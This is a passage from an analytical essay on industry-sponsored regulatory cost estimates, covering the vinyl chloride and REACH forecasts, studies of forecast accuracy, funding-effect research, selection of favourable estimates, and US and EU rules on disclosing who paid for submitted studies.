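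OSHA hired its own consultant, Foster D. Snell, which concluded that producers could not stay under a 1 ppm ceiling with existing technology. Snell's cost estimate of about $1 billion became the most credible in the debate. But a Labor Department report, covered in the Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Unit Defends Vinyl Chloride Curbs* (1974), found the technology readily available. In October OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm averaged over an eight-hour shift, with short peaks of up to 5 ppm, although it had no evidence that any producer had reached that level.

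The producers complied within 18 months. Two decades later, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) put actual spending at $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of Snell's figure. Costs rose and some capacity was lost, but the report found little sign of financial strain. Part of the saving came from a new process, on the market within a year of the rule, that stripped leftover gas out of the resin and also improved production.

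The case has become a standard example of industry exaggeration, yet the billion-dollar forecast came from the agency's own consultant. Arthur D. Little's figure was further from reality, but a ratio between it and what firms spent would be meaningless, because the figure measures a year's lost output after a shutdown and the spending was the cost of staying open. The mistake was assuming that the rule would close the plants, which an official could have questioned without knowing any chemistry. In January 1975, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the standard was infeasible, according to ELR's summary of *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA* (1975).

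The Office of Technology Assessment warned against drawing broad conclusions from the episode. Since the late 1970s, agencies have published fuller analyses earlier, and critics have had more chances to criticize them.

### REACH

In 2003 the European Commission proposed REACH, a law that makes companies register the chemicals they make or import and supply data on their hazards. Arthur D. Little also estimated the effects of this law, for the BDI, the federation of German industry. Its scenarios ranged from a 1.4 percent to a 20.2 percent loss of manufacturing output, and from 150,000 to 2.35 million lost jobs. The highest job figure is almost sixteen times the lowest, so the method could not determine even the order of magnitude of the job losses.

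Outsourcing-Pharma's *Euro Parliament unveils REACH study* (2004) describes another study by the consultancy's German arm, which forecast a 2.9 percent loss of GDP and a 24.7 percent loss of production. According to the article, the European Parliament's industry committee commissioned the study. An official sorting the studies by funder would have classed it as independent, although the same firm had already produced similar forecasts for industry.

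Mercer, another consultancy, reached similarly gloomy conclusions for French industry. *Europe's Global REACH*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes most regulation, drew on Mercer's work to argue that the official estimates mostly covered the cost of filing registrations and left out both later stages of the law, such as bans, and the indirect costs to companies that use chemicals. The objection is sound in principle. If a supplier drops a chemical because testing it doesn't pay, its customers have to find a substitute and may have to redesign their products. The dispute was about how large these indirect costs would be.

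In *The True Costs of REACH*, Ackerman and Massey (2004) calculated the costs of registration and testing from the bottom up, made their own estimate of the indirect costs, and criticised the best-known industry study in an appendix. The environmental news service edie reported the figures from their team at Tufts University. The team put direct costs at about €3.5 billion over 11 years, more than 50 percent above the Commission's estimate, and indirect costs at one and a half times the direct costs. It calculated that indirect costs in Arthur D. Little's study for the BDI were 650 times the direct costs. Applied to €3.5 billion, that ratio would give about €2.3 trillion, roughly Germany's annual economic output at the time.

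Ackerman and Massey's sponsor also had a view on the law. The Nordic Council of Ministers published their work, and Sweden's environment minister cited it to argue that the costs were manageable. Their direct-cost estimate still deserves some extra trust, because it was higher than the Commission's, which did not help the law's supporters.

Industry then paid for a study that undercut its own earlier ones. UNICE, the European employers' association, and CEFIC, the chemical industry's association, hired KPMG to study particular supply chains. KPMG's *REACH* (2005) describes a memorandum of understanding that preceded the work, and the parties' advance agreement on the method and on how to treat testing costs. Two campaign groups, WWF and the European Environmental Bureau, summarised the results in a statement that the Brazilian group Pick-upau (2005) republished. KPMG found that registration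 costs would not drive any important chemical off the market, that supply chains would largely absorb the costs or pass them on, and that companies were unlikely to reformulate products. Only one firm, an importer, expected to lose some minor substances.

The campaigners supported the law and chose what to highlight, and a handful of supply chains cannot yield a national total. But KPMG looked for the withdrawal of chemicals that other firms need, which is the mechanism behind the large indirect costs, and found little of it. The advance agreement on method probably mattered, since it prevented the sponsor from choosing a different method after seeing the results.

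Later reviews can test only part of the original forecasts. REACH took effect in 2007, shortly before a financial crisis that would have hidden any effect on GDP. The law had also changed by then. The International Chemical Secretariat (2004), which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, complained that the debate over costs had already led to a heavily diluted proposal. Reviewers have therefore concentrated on narrower costs. The European Parliament's *The Consequences of REACH for SMEs*, for example, compares the Commission's figures with those of CSES, a consultancy that evaluated the law. A review for Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2021), found that several studies had already covered the costs and turned to the gaps in research on the benefits.

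### Counting across many rules

Two cases cannot establish a tendency. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared forecasts with outcomes for 28 environmental and workplace safety rules and found that the forecast of total cost was too high for 14 and too low for 3. Their working paper, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), reviews an earlier set of 25 rules one by one. It counts a forecast as accurate if the outcome fell within 25 percent of the forecast or inside the agency's range.

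| 25 rules, 1999 version | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

(The abstract of the working paper gives 6 rather than 2 for underestimates of total cost, which looks like a slip from the row for unit costs.)

The best-known study of the subject used only agencies' forecasts. It excluded industry's because firms may overstate costs for strategic reasons. It is therefore evidence about agencies and did not test whether industry exaggerates, though some people cite it to show that.

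It also gives weaker support than the totals suggest for the idea that agencies overstate compliance costs. At OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the estimates of cost per unit were too high for six rules and too low for six. The agencies overestimated total costs largely because the rules removed less pollution than they had predicted. In four of the twelve overestimates, the authors noted that firms had complied to a very different degree from what the agency assumed.

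| Rule | Agency's forecast | Measured afterwards | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills modernised to meet foreign competition |
| Lead in secondary smelters, 1978 | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million | Firms relied on respirators and hygiene |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year | Analysts overlooked an existing substitute |
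| Wastewater monitoring in Ontario, 1988 | C$43.6 million | C$50.9 million | Errors in single industries partly cancelled out |
| Powered platforms on tall buildings, 1989 | Saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a $0.6 million saving and a $0.4 million cost | A slump in construction |

Low spending under the lead rule can mislead. Smelters spent a fraction of the forecast cost, but in 1994 most of them still had more lead in the air than even the old, looser limit allowed.

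Harrington and colleagues also had a sponsor, the EPA, which paid for part of their work, and Morgenstern was on leave from a senior post there. Their finding that agencies do not systematically understate costs suited the EPA, but their finding that agencies often overstate the pollution a rule will remove did not. They published every case so that others could dispute the classification.

There is much less evidence comparing industry's forecasts with an agency's. Harrington and colleagues report two examples. In 1980 the consultancy Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared forecasts of spending on pollution equipment with what companies later reported. The EPA's figures ranged from 26 percent too low to 156 percent too high, with overestimates more common, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. In the second example, industry estimated in 1994 that California's standard for low-emission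 cars would cost $788 per car, while the state estimated $114. The state's 1998 survey found a cost of $83, which means industry's estimate was more than nine times too high and the state's was less than one and a half times the actual cost.

In both examples industry overestimated by more than the regulator did, but the size of the error varies too much to justify a standard discount, so dividing every sponsored estimate by nine would be as arbitrary as accepting it unchanged.

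Later work has mostly confirmed that agencies tend to overestimate costs. By 2011 at least ten surveys had examined comparisons of forecast and actual costs, and every one found that the forecasts were too high in most cases. In 2022 the EPA reassessed its rule on mercury from power plants and concluded that it had overestimated the cost. Legal Planet (2022), an environmental law blog, added that if the energy market would have cut some of the pollution anyway, the forecast of benefits is also uncertain.

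Resources for the Future, the institute where Harrington and colleagues worked, later ran a larger programme of 34 retrospective reviews. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that of 22 rules or requirements with a benefit forecast, the forecast was at least 25 percent too high for ten, about right for six and too low for six. Agencies therefore have no more reason to accept estimates without correction from groups that favour a rule than from groups that oppose it.

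### Problems with the comparisons

Rules often change after their costs are forecast. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of twelve rules, all of which gained cost-saving changes during development. If nobody updates the forecast, it describes a stricter rule than the one firms obeyed, and part of the overestimate comes from that difference. Some early estimates for cotton dust were far above the final one, but they were for drafts with much tighter limits.

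Comparing forecasts with actual costs is especially misleading for sponsored estimates, because trade associations estimate the cost of the proposed rule, and a persuasive estimate may lead the agency to weaken it. The forecast then looks much too high beside the cost of the weaker final rule, and nobody can observe what the original proposal would have cost.

Delay has a similar effect. While governments negotiated the phase-out of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, firms spent two years searching for substitutes. By the early 1990s most new American car air conditioners used a compound that no one could produce commercially in 1986. If the rule had applied at once, the early, higher cost estimates might have been more accurate.

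Ex post figures are also weaker than the word "measured" suggests. They often come from the same firms that had a reason to exaggerate beforehand, and those firms may still hope for repeal. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a paper submitted to the White House budget office, points out that firms' cost data are often confidential, that analysts extrapolate from very small samples, and that firms reporting their own costs have an incentive to report high ones. The California figure of $83 per car has the opposite problem, since it came from the regulator that had promised a low cost. Every ex post figure also depends on a guess about what firms would have spent without the rule. Textile mills were replacing old machines anyway, so someone had to decide how much of the cost of new equipment to attribute to the dust standard.

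The cases people remember may also exaggerate the error. The usual example of a wildly wrong forecast comes from the American programme for trading permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Early industry estimates went as high as $1,500 a ton, and by 1999 permits were selling for about $150. Dallas Burtraw, an economist who studied the programme, said the proper comparison was between a forecast of $250 and a price of about $125, which makes the forecast about twice the price rather than ten times.

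Harrington and colleagues asked more than 50 experts for cases. Some experts were sure that good evidence existed for a particular rule, but the researchers couldn't find it. Eight of the 25 rules in the sample relied on prices or tradable permits, a far higher share than among rules in general, and agencies overestimated the cost of seven of those eight. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may therefore lean towards overestimates.

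They also describe a mechanism that would produce overestimates even if analysts were unbiased. When an agency's draft figure is much too low, the affected firms complain and the agency corrects it, but hardly anyone objects to a figure that is much too high. The errors left in the final estimate are therefore mostly overestimates.

Regulators sometimes underestimate costs. When the EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb in 1988, it put the cost at $135 million, but the substitutes worked so badly on potatoes that the spread of one virus may have cost more than $100 million by itself, and the agency later allowed some use again. A vehicle inspection programme cost slightly more per car than forecast and cut emissions far less than promised. A federal rule requiring a third brake light on cars cost about twice what officials had predicted, though Harrington and colleagues left it out of their study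 because it isn't an environmental rule. In three of five hazardous-waste rules that two other economists examined, the EPA had omitted a category of waste, such as batteries and fluorescent lamps. Exempting that waste later saved an estimated $200 million.

Both sides of the comparison leave out some costs. Agencies rarely try to estimate discouraged investment, delayed innovation or managers' lost time for a single rule. Two 1990 models of the whole American economy put the long-run social cost of environmental regulation 30 to 50 percent above direct spending. That supports the industry complaint that direct costs understate the total. It also makes the Tufts team's allowance of 150 percent for REACH look generous, and 650 times look impossible.

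The direction of the error depends on what the sponsor stands to gain and can even reverse, so industry sponsorship is only a rough guide to it. The economist Kwerel showed in 1977 that firms facing a pollution tax gain by understating their costs, because the regulator will then set a lower tax, while firms facing tradable permits gain by overstating them. A company that already owns an alternative to the regulated product may welcome a rule that burdens its rivals. Du Pont held patents on promising substitutes for CFCs, and Harrington and colleagues suggest that it may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share.

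### The general evidence for a funding effect

A funding effect is a tendency for studies to favour their funders. Researchers usually look for it by comparing the results of many studies of the same question, grouped by funder. Readers already expect such an effect. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) found that a conflict of interest reduced trust in an economics paper by 28 percent on average, though this does not show how biased such papers are.

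In conference slides with preliminary results, Sibille, Bruns and Hambuckers note that medical researchers have studied conflicts of interest extensively, while economists studying publication bias have looked mainly at things like data-sharing rules and peer review.

One of the clearer economic studies concerns publicly funded research. *Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) collected 54 studies of quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. Papers by central bank staff reported larger effects on output and inflation than papers by academics did, and staff who found larger effects on output went on to better careers. This pattern could appear without anyone falsifying results. An agency that evaluates its own rule is in a similar position to a central bank that studies its own policy.

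Cost-effectiveness studies in health economics are the closest parallel to compliance-cost studies, because their analysts also choose the assumptions in their models. They estimate what a treatment costs per year of healthy life gained, and health systems often pay only if the figure falls under a threshold such as $50,000. Bell and colleagues (2006), in *Bias in Published Cost Effectiveness Studies*, reviewed 494 studies and found that, after adjusting for other differences, the odds of a result under $50,000 were 3.2 times as high when industry had paid. Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry Sponsorship Bias in Cost Effectiveness Analysis*, reviewed 8,192 analyses and put the odds ratio at about 2.1.

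Those are odds ratios, so they overstate the difference in percentages. If 60 percent of independent studies came in under the threshold, an odds ratio of 2.1 would mean that about 76 percent of sponsored ones did. Sponsors may also pay mainly for studies of treatments they already expect to do well, which would produce a gap without any bias in the analysis.

Medicine has the largest body of evidence. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers comparing industry-funded drug and device studies with others. The industry-funded studies reported favourable results 27 percent more often and favourable conclusions 34 percent more often. They did no worse on most standard checks for a badly run trial, so a reviewer who examined each trial on its merits would have missed the pattern.

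The effect can be much larger when authors review other people's work. Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013) examined systematic reviews on sugary drinks and weight gain. Reviews whose authors had financial ties to the food industry were five times as likely to conclude that the evidence showed no clear link. The sample included only 18 conclusions, and the margin of error runs from 1.3 to 19 times.

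Sponsored research doesn't always favor the sponsor. Barrios and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis of laboratory studies of statins, the cholesterol drugs, which found larger effects in studies without industry sponsorship. One plausible reason is that a drug company deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions on trials wants accurate laboratory results. Companies also want accurate estimates of compliance costs for their own decisions, so their internal budgets are probably more accurate than the figures they send to an agency.

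Ideological interests could matter as well as financial ones. LSE Business Review's *Conflicts of interest may bias research in finance and economics* (2021) mentions evidence that American lenders and fund managers lend and invest abroad partly according to how close they are politically to the foreign government. If ideology affects people who lose money when they are wrong, it can also affect a foundation's grantees, who don't face that loss.

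Estimates of harm can have the same problem as estimates of compliance cost. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, examined 27 estimates of the global cost of cybercrime, which governments and AI companies might use to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. The estimates range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. The authors warn that many headline figures from cybersecurity vendors may be inflated, since large damages are good publicity for firms that sell protection. Their own estimate, based on victim surveys and data on security spending, is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

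### Choosing among honest estimates

Lundh and colleagues' finding raises a puzzle, since the sponsored studies lean one way while most checks find nothing wrong with them. Selection can explain it. Suppose a sponsor asks *k* consultants the same question. All of them are honest, and each reports the true cost *μ* plus a random error that is as likely to be high as low, with a standard deviation of *σ*. The sponsor publishes the highest answer and puts the others in a drawer. On average the published figure is then

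*μ* + *c*<sub>*k*</sub> × *σ*

where *c*<sub>*k*</sub> is the average value of the largest of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution. The last column below assumes a true cost of €100 million and a standard deviation of €30 million.

| Estimates commissioned | Average excess, in standard deviations | Chance that the published figure is too high | Average published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
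| 1 | 0 | 50% | €100 million |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% | €117 million |
| 3 | 0.85 | 88% | €125 million |
| 5 | 1.16 | 97% | €135 million |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9% | €146 million |

A sponsor who pays for three studies gets more than half the excess that a sponsor of ten gets, so a medium-sized trade association can afford the practice.

In a bottom-up cost estimate, errors usually multiply rather than add. If honest analysts typically differ by a factor of 1.25, the highest of three estimates will typically be about 1.2 times the true cost, and the highest of five about 1.3 times. If they differ by a factor of 2, the multiples are about 1.8 and 2.2. Choosing the highest estimate therefore overstates the cost far more where less is known. In the dispute over the EU's AI Act, reasonable people put the share of AI covered at 10 to 35 percent, so the spread there is closer to a factor of 2 than to 1.25.

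If the consultants all rely on the same survey of the association's members, their errors will be correlated, and the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is that correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, picking the highest of three estimates gives an excess of 0.60 standard deviations instead of 0.85. But any bias in the survey remains in every estimate, and commissioning more estimates won't reveal it.

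Sponsors can hire a consultancy known for high estimates, ask one consultant to run a model with several sets of inputs, or cancel a project when the interim results disappoint. These practices can have much the same effect as commissioning five reports and suppressing four, which few sponsors do. Selection can also occur without any one sponsor choosing among studies. If ten associations each commission one study and only those with alarming results publish, the agency receives a selected set.

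The Common Sense Institute's Colorado study comes close to showing what it would look like for a sponsor to publish all its estimates. Its five job-loss estimates model different effects, so they aren't repeated attempts at one number. But because the institute published the other four alongside the best-known one, an official could at least see how much the answer depended on the choice of scenario.

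An official who judges each study only on its merits will miss the bias that selection introduces. Even if the data are real, the method is defensible and the consultant believes the whole report, the highest of five estimates is too high 97 times in 100. Knowing who paid helps a little, because it shows which way the choice would lean. To correct the figure, the official would also need to know how many estimates the sponsor obtained (*k*) and how widely they varied (*σ*), and would then subtract *c*<sub>*k*</sub> × *σ*. A sponsor who obtained only one estimate has good reason to disclose that, since the figure would then need no correction for selection.

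The biases of rival sponsors cancel out only if both sides search equally hard for a favorable estimate. If industry publishes the highest of five estimates and a campaign group the lowest of five, the midpoint is right on average, though the two figures will be about 2.3 standard deviations apart. If the campaign group could afford only one study, the midpoint is too high by 0.58 standard deviations on average. The second case is probably more common. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of EPA water-pollution rules from the 1970s, which found that the affected industries sent most of the comments and practically all of those on specific costs.

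Selection can't explain the 650-fold ratio in the REACH study or the forecast that every PVC plant would shut down, because honest answers to the right question wouldn't plausibly differ by that much. But selection can make an agency's own cost estimate too low. Harrington and colleagues describe work on public construction projects, where planners choose each component partly because its estimated cost is low. Even if the estimates are unbiased overall, the chosen ones are more likely to be underestimates, so the project overruns. They see no reason why this shouldn't apply to regulation, where an agency that picks the version of a rule that looks cheapest will tend to pick one whose cost it has underestimated.

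## What submitters must disclose about who paid

Sponsors may choose which estimate to publish, so an official correcting for that selection needs to know how many estimates the sponsor bought and how much say it had in the published one. No general US law requires submitters to disclose either, or even the sponsor's name. The Administrative Procedure Act lets interested people send an agency "written data, views, or arguments" without disclosing who paid for the data. Public Citizen complains that companies can therefore attach sham studies to their comments without revealing who funded them. The Center for Progressive Reform, in *Conflict Disclosures for Regulatory Science*, objects that agencies ask less of private research than scientific journal editors do.

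Agencies can still ask who paid, and a few have. The Food and Drug Administration makes drug companies report the financial interests of the doctors who run their trials. In 2013 OSHA asked people commenting on its proposed limit for silica dust to disclose who had funded any studies they submitted, though disclosure was voluntary.

The same year, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure but cannot bind them, recommended going much further. Under its Recommendation 2013-3, agencies would require a conflict-of-interest statement with all scientific research submitted to inform a decision. The statement would name the funder and say whether the researcher had the legal right to design the study, interpret the data and publish the result without the sponsor's approval. If the sponsor had control, the agency would tell the public what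 kind. If the data's owner refused to share it, the agency would note the refusal and explain why it used the results anyway.

The recommendation covers the natural sciences, mathematics, statistics, computer science and "other allied fields". It does not list economics, and the research behind it dealt with natural science. An agency could therefore follow it fully without asking anything about a compliance-cost study. A company commenting on an AI hiring rule would have to explain who funded its tests of the software's error rate, but not who funded the estimate of the rule's cost.

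Even in the natural sciences, each agency decides whether to adopt the recommendation. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, cited it when asking the EPA's programme for assessing chemical hazards to name the funders of comments and meeting presentations. The group's example was work on hexavalent chromium that a chemical industry association had paid for and a consultancy presented at one of the programme's meetings.

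### Courts, journals and registers

Federal appeals courts require more funding disclosure from an outside group that files a brief than agencies require from one that files a study. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid 2026) quotes the current Rule 29, which requires the group to disclose whether anyone other than itself, its members or its lawyers gave money intended for the brief, and to name each such person. Because members are exempt, a company can avoid being named by joining the group before paying for the brief.

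In September 2025 the federal judiciary sent the Supreme Court an amendment that would have narrowed that exemption by requiring a group to name members who had belonged for less than a year and gave more than $100 towards a brief. The judiciary's Executive Committee then raised concerns. Opponents relied on a line of Supreme Court cases, beginning with *NAACP v. Alabama* in 1958, which recognise that exposing an organisation's members can deter people from joining. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, in *U.S. Courts Withdraw Disastrous Donor Privacy Rule Change for Amicus Filers* (2026), welcomed the package's withdrawal that March.

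The advisory committee voted 5 to 1 in April to drop the new-member provision, partly because nobody had shown how common the evasion was. Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026) reports that the judiciary's main rules committee approved the rest unanimously on 3 June. The revised version would require a group less than a year old to give its creation date, and any group to disclose if a party to the case owns or controls it. It still has to pass the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress, so on the usual timetable it cannot take effect before December 2027.

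The privacy objection is weaker for a commissioned study, where disclosure reveals one commercial contract between a consultancy and its client, than for a membership list, which exposes people who only joined. It is stronger for a think tank than for a consultancy if the think tank's donors gave to its general budget and may never have heard of the study.

Economics journals have the most relevant rules. Since 2012 the American Economic Association (AEA) has required authors to name whoever funded the research, and any interested party that has paid them $10,000 or more over the previous three years. Authors must also disclose whether anyone had the right to review the paper before it circulated. But the policy applies only to papers submitted to AEA journals, and a consultancy writing for a trade association has no reason to submit its work there.

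The EU's Transparency Register collects information about organisations rather than documents. Registered lobby groups estimate their annual lobbying spending, and the European Commission's consultation form has a field for the register number. Nonprofits and think tanks must name a donor only if the gift exceeds both €10,000 and 10 percent of their budget. A think tank with twenty equal donors would name none of them, and even a complete list would not show which donor had paid for which study. UK departments ask for less. They usually want to know whether a reply comes from an individual or an organisation and whom the organisation represents, but they have no general rule on disclosing who funded the attached evidence.

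### The retirement-advice study

In the best-known dispute over a sponsored estimate in finance, the sponsor was publicly known. In 2015 the US Labor Department proposed that brokers advising on retirement accounts should act in their clients' best interest, because commissions gave them a reason to recommend expensive funds. The Capital Group, one of the largest American fund managers, paid the consultancy Economists Incorporated for a cost-benefit analysis, in which the economists Robert Litan and Hal Singer concluded that the rule could leave savers worse off.

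Litan presented the study to a Senate subcommittee on 21 July. A footnote in his written testimony, which the Senate HELP Committee published, disclosed the Capital Group's support and added that he and Singer were "solely responsible for the analysis and conclusions". Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supported the rule, sent him further questions after the hearing. Litan replied that the firm had received $85,000, of which his share was $38,800, and that nobody else had paid. He also wrote that the Capital Group had given him and Singer "feedback on our initial outline and some editorial comments", and some references to follow up.

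On 24 September Warren (2015) asked the Labor Secretary to consider these facts when weighing any comment that cited the study, which she called "highly compensated and editorially compromised". Four days later Warren wrote to the Brookings Institution, the think tank where Litan held an unpaid fellowship, arguing that his answers contradicted the claim of sole responsibility. Litan told the Washington Examiner that a senior Brookings official called him that Tuesday about the "distress" the affair was causing, and that he offered to resign.

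Brookings gave a narrower reason than Warren's. Its president, Talbott (2015), wrote in *Letter to The Wall Street Journal* that neither the substance of the testimony nor Warren's disagreement had played any part. Litan had broken a new rule by identifying himself with Brookings in a document for the hearing. According to Talbott, Litan had also disclosed corporate "support" without making clear that he was a paid consultant. Three days earlier, Litan (2015) had written in *Why Elizabeth Warren is going after this man* that he hadn't known about the rule. Talbott wrote that, a month before testifying, Litan had co-signed a letter setting it out. He also wrote that he had never accused Litan of hiding a conflict of interest and did not doubt the quality of the research.

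The Hill's *Dem economists attack Elizabeth Warren over Brookings firing* quotes a letter in which five Democratic economists defended Litan. They asked critics to rebut the paper instead of treating its author as corrupt, and noted that advocacy groups pay for policy research too. One of the five was Singer, the study's co-author. Jane Dokko, a policy director at a Brookings-affiliated project, had already argued the other side in July. She wrote that studies for special interests don't go through the anonymous review that academic work must pass, and that their authors may report results selectively.

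Warren's charge of contradiction seems overstated, since academics routinely accept comments on a draft and remain responsible for it. Her point about the outline is better. An outline determines what a study will count, so a sponsor who comments on it can influence the answer without changing any figures. Litan's statement that he accepts consulting work only where he agrees with the sponsor is more useful. He meant it as proof of sincerity, and it probably is, but it also means that a client can know his likely conclusion before hiring him and has no need to edit anything.

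A few critics did address the substance. In HuffPost, the consumer advocate Barbara Roper argued that Litan and Singer had misread the rule, which let individual brokers keep earning commissions if they met certain conditions. She added that one of the main benefits they credited to brokers, keeping clients from selling in a crash, was supported by an analysis of a type of fund, not of brokers. Litan replied that many brokers had told Congress the conditions were too burdensome to use, and that he and Singer had already halved the published estimate of what advice is worth.

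Litan took the Labor Department's figures to imply that the rule would gain savers about 0.25 percent of their assets a year, and he and Singer valued a broker's advice at 0.44 percent. If both percentages apply to the same accounts, the rule does net harm only if savers holding more than 57 percent of the assets lose their advice. An official could have asked for evidence on that point without knowing who had paid for the study.

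### The payday-loan studies

In the payday-loan cases, the published disclosure was false or incomplete, and only the authors' emails revealed this. Payday loans are small, expensive loans that borrowers repay from their next wages, and critics argue that many people borrow again and again. Marc Fusaro, an economist at Arkansas Tech University, and Patricia Cirillo, who worked for a research firm, studied whether high interest causes this repeat borrowing. They arranged interest-free loans for some borrowers and found that those borrowers took about as long to get out of debt as the rest.

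The paper's acknowledgement named the Consumer Credit Research Foundation as the survey's funder and included a statement that the foundation "exercised no control over the research or the editorial content". Consumerist's *Payday Lenders Funded Academic Research Favorable To Payday Lending* (2015) reports that the foundation got money from Dollar Financial Group, a payday lender, an industry tie that the acknowledgement did not disclose.

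The statement about control was worse. Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, used open-records law to obtain Fusaro's correspondence with Hilary Miller, the lawyer who ran the foundation. According to HuffPost's *Emails Show Pro-Payday Loan Study Was Edited* (2019), the industry paid Fusaro at least $39,912 and Cirillo an undisclosed sum, and received early drafts in return. It sent line-by-line revisions, suggested deleting a section that reflected badly on lenders, and removed a disclosure of its role in preparing the paper.

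Miller commissioned another study from Jennifer Lewis Priestley, a professor of statistics at Kennesaw State University in Georgia, on what happens to the credit scores of people who keep renewing their loans. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports a $30,000 contract, payable on completion. The study's findings favored the industry, and the Los Angeles Times (2019) describes a year of emails in which Miller suggested research to cite and the type of data to use, and complained about the punctuation.

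Priestley told the Washington Post that nobody had manipulated her calculations. She said she had barely known what a payday loan was and had seen a chance for two students to do interesting work with data. "The math is what is important here," she said. The watchdog Campaign for Accountability claims in *Academic for Hire* that Miller designed and edited the paper. Both accounts can be true. Correct arithmetic on data that the sponsor suggested can still give the answer the sponsor wanted, and a statistician new to the subject would find that hard to notice.

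The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which was preparing rules on these loans, found the weaknesses in the Kennesaw study without the emails, which were still secret because Miller's foundation had sued to stop the university from releasing them. The watchdog group won in the Georgia Supreme Court after three years in court. American Banker's *How the payday lending industry shapes academic research* summarises the criticism that the study compared states but ignored differences in who takes out payday loans in each state and how its economy had changed.

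It took a senator's questions and a state supreme court case to bring out a few facts about drafts and fees in the two episodes. Fusaro and Priestley worked for public universities, so open-records laws covered their emails. Most cost studies of AI rules come from consultancies, associations and think tanks, whose emails no such law covers.

### Bills that would require disclosure

Warren later sponsored a bill that would make submitters answer the questions she had put to Litan. Pramila Jayapal and David Cicilline had introduced the first version in December 2021, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Corporate Capture Act* (2021). The U.S. Senate's *Stop Corporate Capture Act* (2024) would amend the rulemaking section of the Administrative Procedure Act. Anyone submitting or citing a scientific, economic or technical study that they had funded, even indirectly, would have to disclose:

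- how much the researcher received, and from whom;
- who could review or revise the study, and how far they did;
- any financial relationship between the researcher and people the rule would affect.

An agency could ignore a submission without these disclosures, although the submitter could add them and resubmit before the comment period closed. The agency would have to publish a notice of conflict if an entity it regulates had supplied at least 10 percent of the money or exercised editorial control.

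The bill leaves several gaps. The public notice applies only to money from entities under the agency's jurisdiction, so it would cover a study funded by an AI company but not a study in favour of the same rule funded by a foundation. Someone who cites a study they didn't fund has to disclose much less. When other financial trade groups featured the Litan and Singer study in their campaign against the retirement rule, for example, only the Capital Group would have had to disclose the fee. The bill also covers only submissions about a proposed or final rule. Miller's associates gave the Kennesaw study to a senior CFPB official in 2015, a year before the bureau proposed its rule, so the bill would not have covered it. Sponsors would not have to mention estimates that they commissioned but never submitted.

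These duties also do not cover the agency's own contractors, since they do not submit comments. The bill does require agencies to publish the changes they make to a draft rule during White House review and to identify which ones another part of government requested.

The latest version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Experts Protect Effective Rules, Transparency, and Stability Act of 2025* (2025), or EXPERTS Act, which went to two House committees in November 2025. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In *Jayapal, Warren Introduce Legislation to Curb Corporate Influence on Federal Regulation* (2025), a press release from Jayapal's office, a Public Citizen official says the bill would fine corporations $250,000 for submitting false information. Jayapal's summary describes the target as companies that lie about whether a rule would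 cost their shareholders money.

A fine of this kind could work when a company tells an agency that a rule would be ruinous but tells investors that it would not. It would be nearly useless against a consultant's forecast, which can be far too high even if nobody lied.

A disclosure requirement might be more likely to pass as a separate bill. Both bills would also make courts defer to agencies' readings of the law and would exclude companies from negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency drafts a proposal together with the parties it affects. Much of the opposition is to those provisions. The American Action Forum's *Assessing the Stop Corporate Capture Act* argues that the act would make agencies more likely to regulate as far as possible, whatever the economic consequences. Requiring submitters to name a study's funder would hardly have that effect.

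### What disclosure does to readers and authors

Supporters of these bills assume that officials will read a study more accurately if they know who sponsored it. Barrios and colleagues measured a 28 percent fall in trust, which shows that people do react to a conflict of interest. But an official can't use that figure to adjust a cost estimate, because trusting a €31 billion estimate 28 percent less doesn't mean believing that the cost is €22 billion.

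Disclosure may also lead readers to discount good studies along with bad ones. In a 2012 experiment, Kesselheim and colleagues sent doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigour and funding. Doctors were much less willing to prescribe a drug when they read that industry had paid for the trial, even when the trial was among the most rigorous. Sponsors that expect the same discount regardless of rigour have less reason to fund careful work.

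Disclosure can also change what authors write. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking volunteers to estimate the value of a jar of coins they could see only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look sent each volunteer a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The dollar figures below are rounded.

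| How the adviser earned money | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Yes | $16 | $14 |
| High estimates | No | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates | Yes | $24 | $18 |

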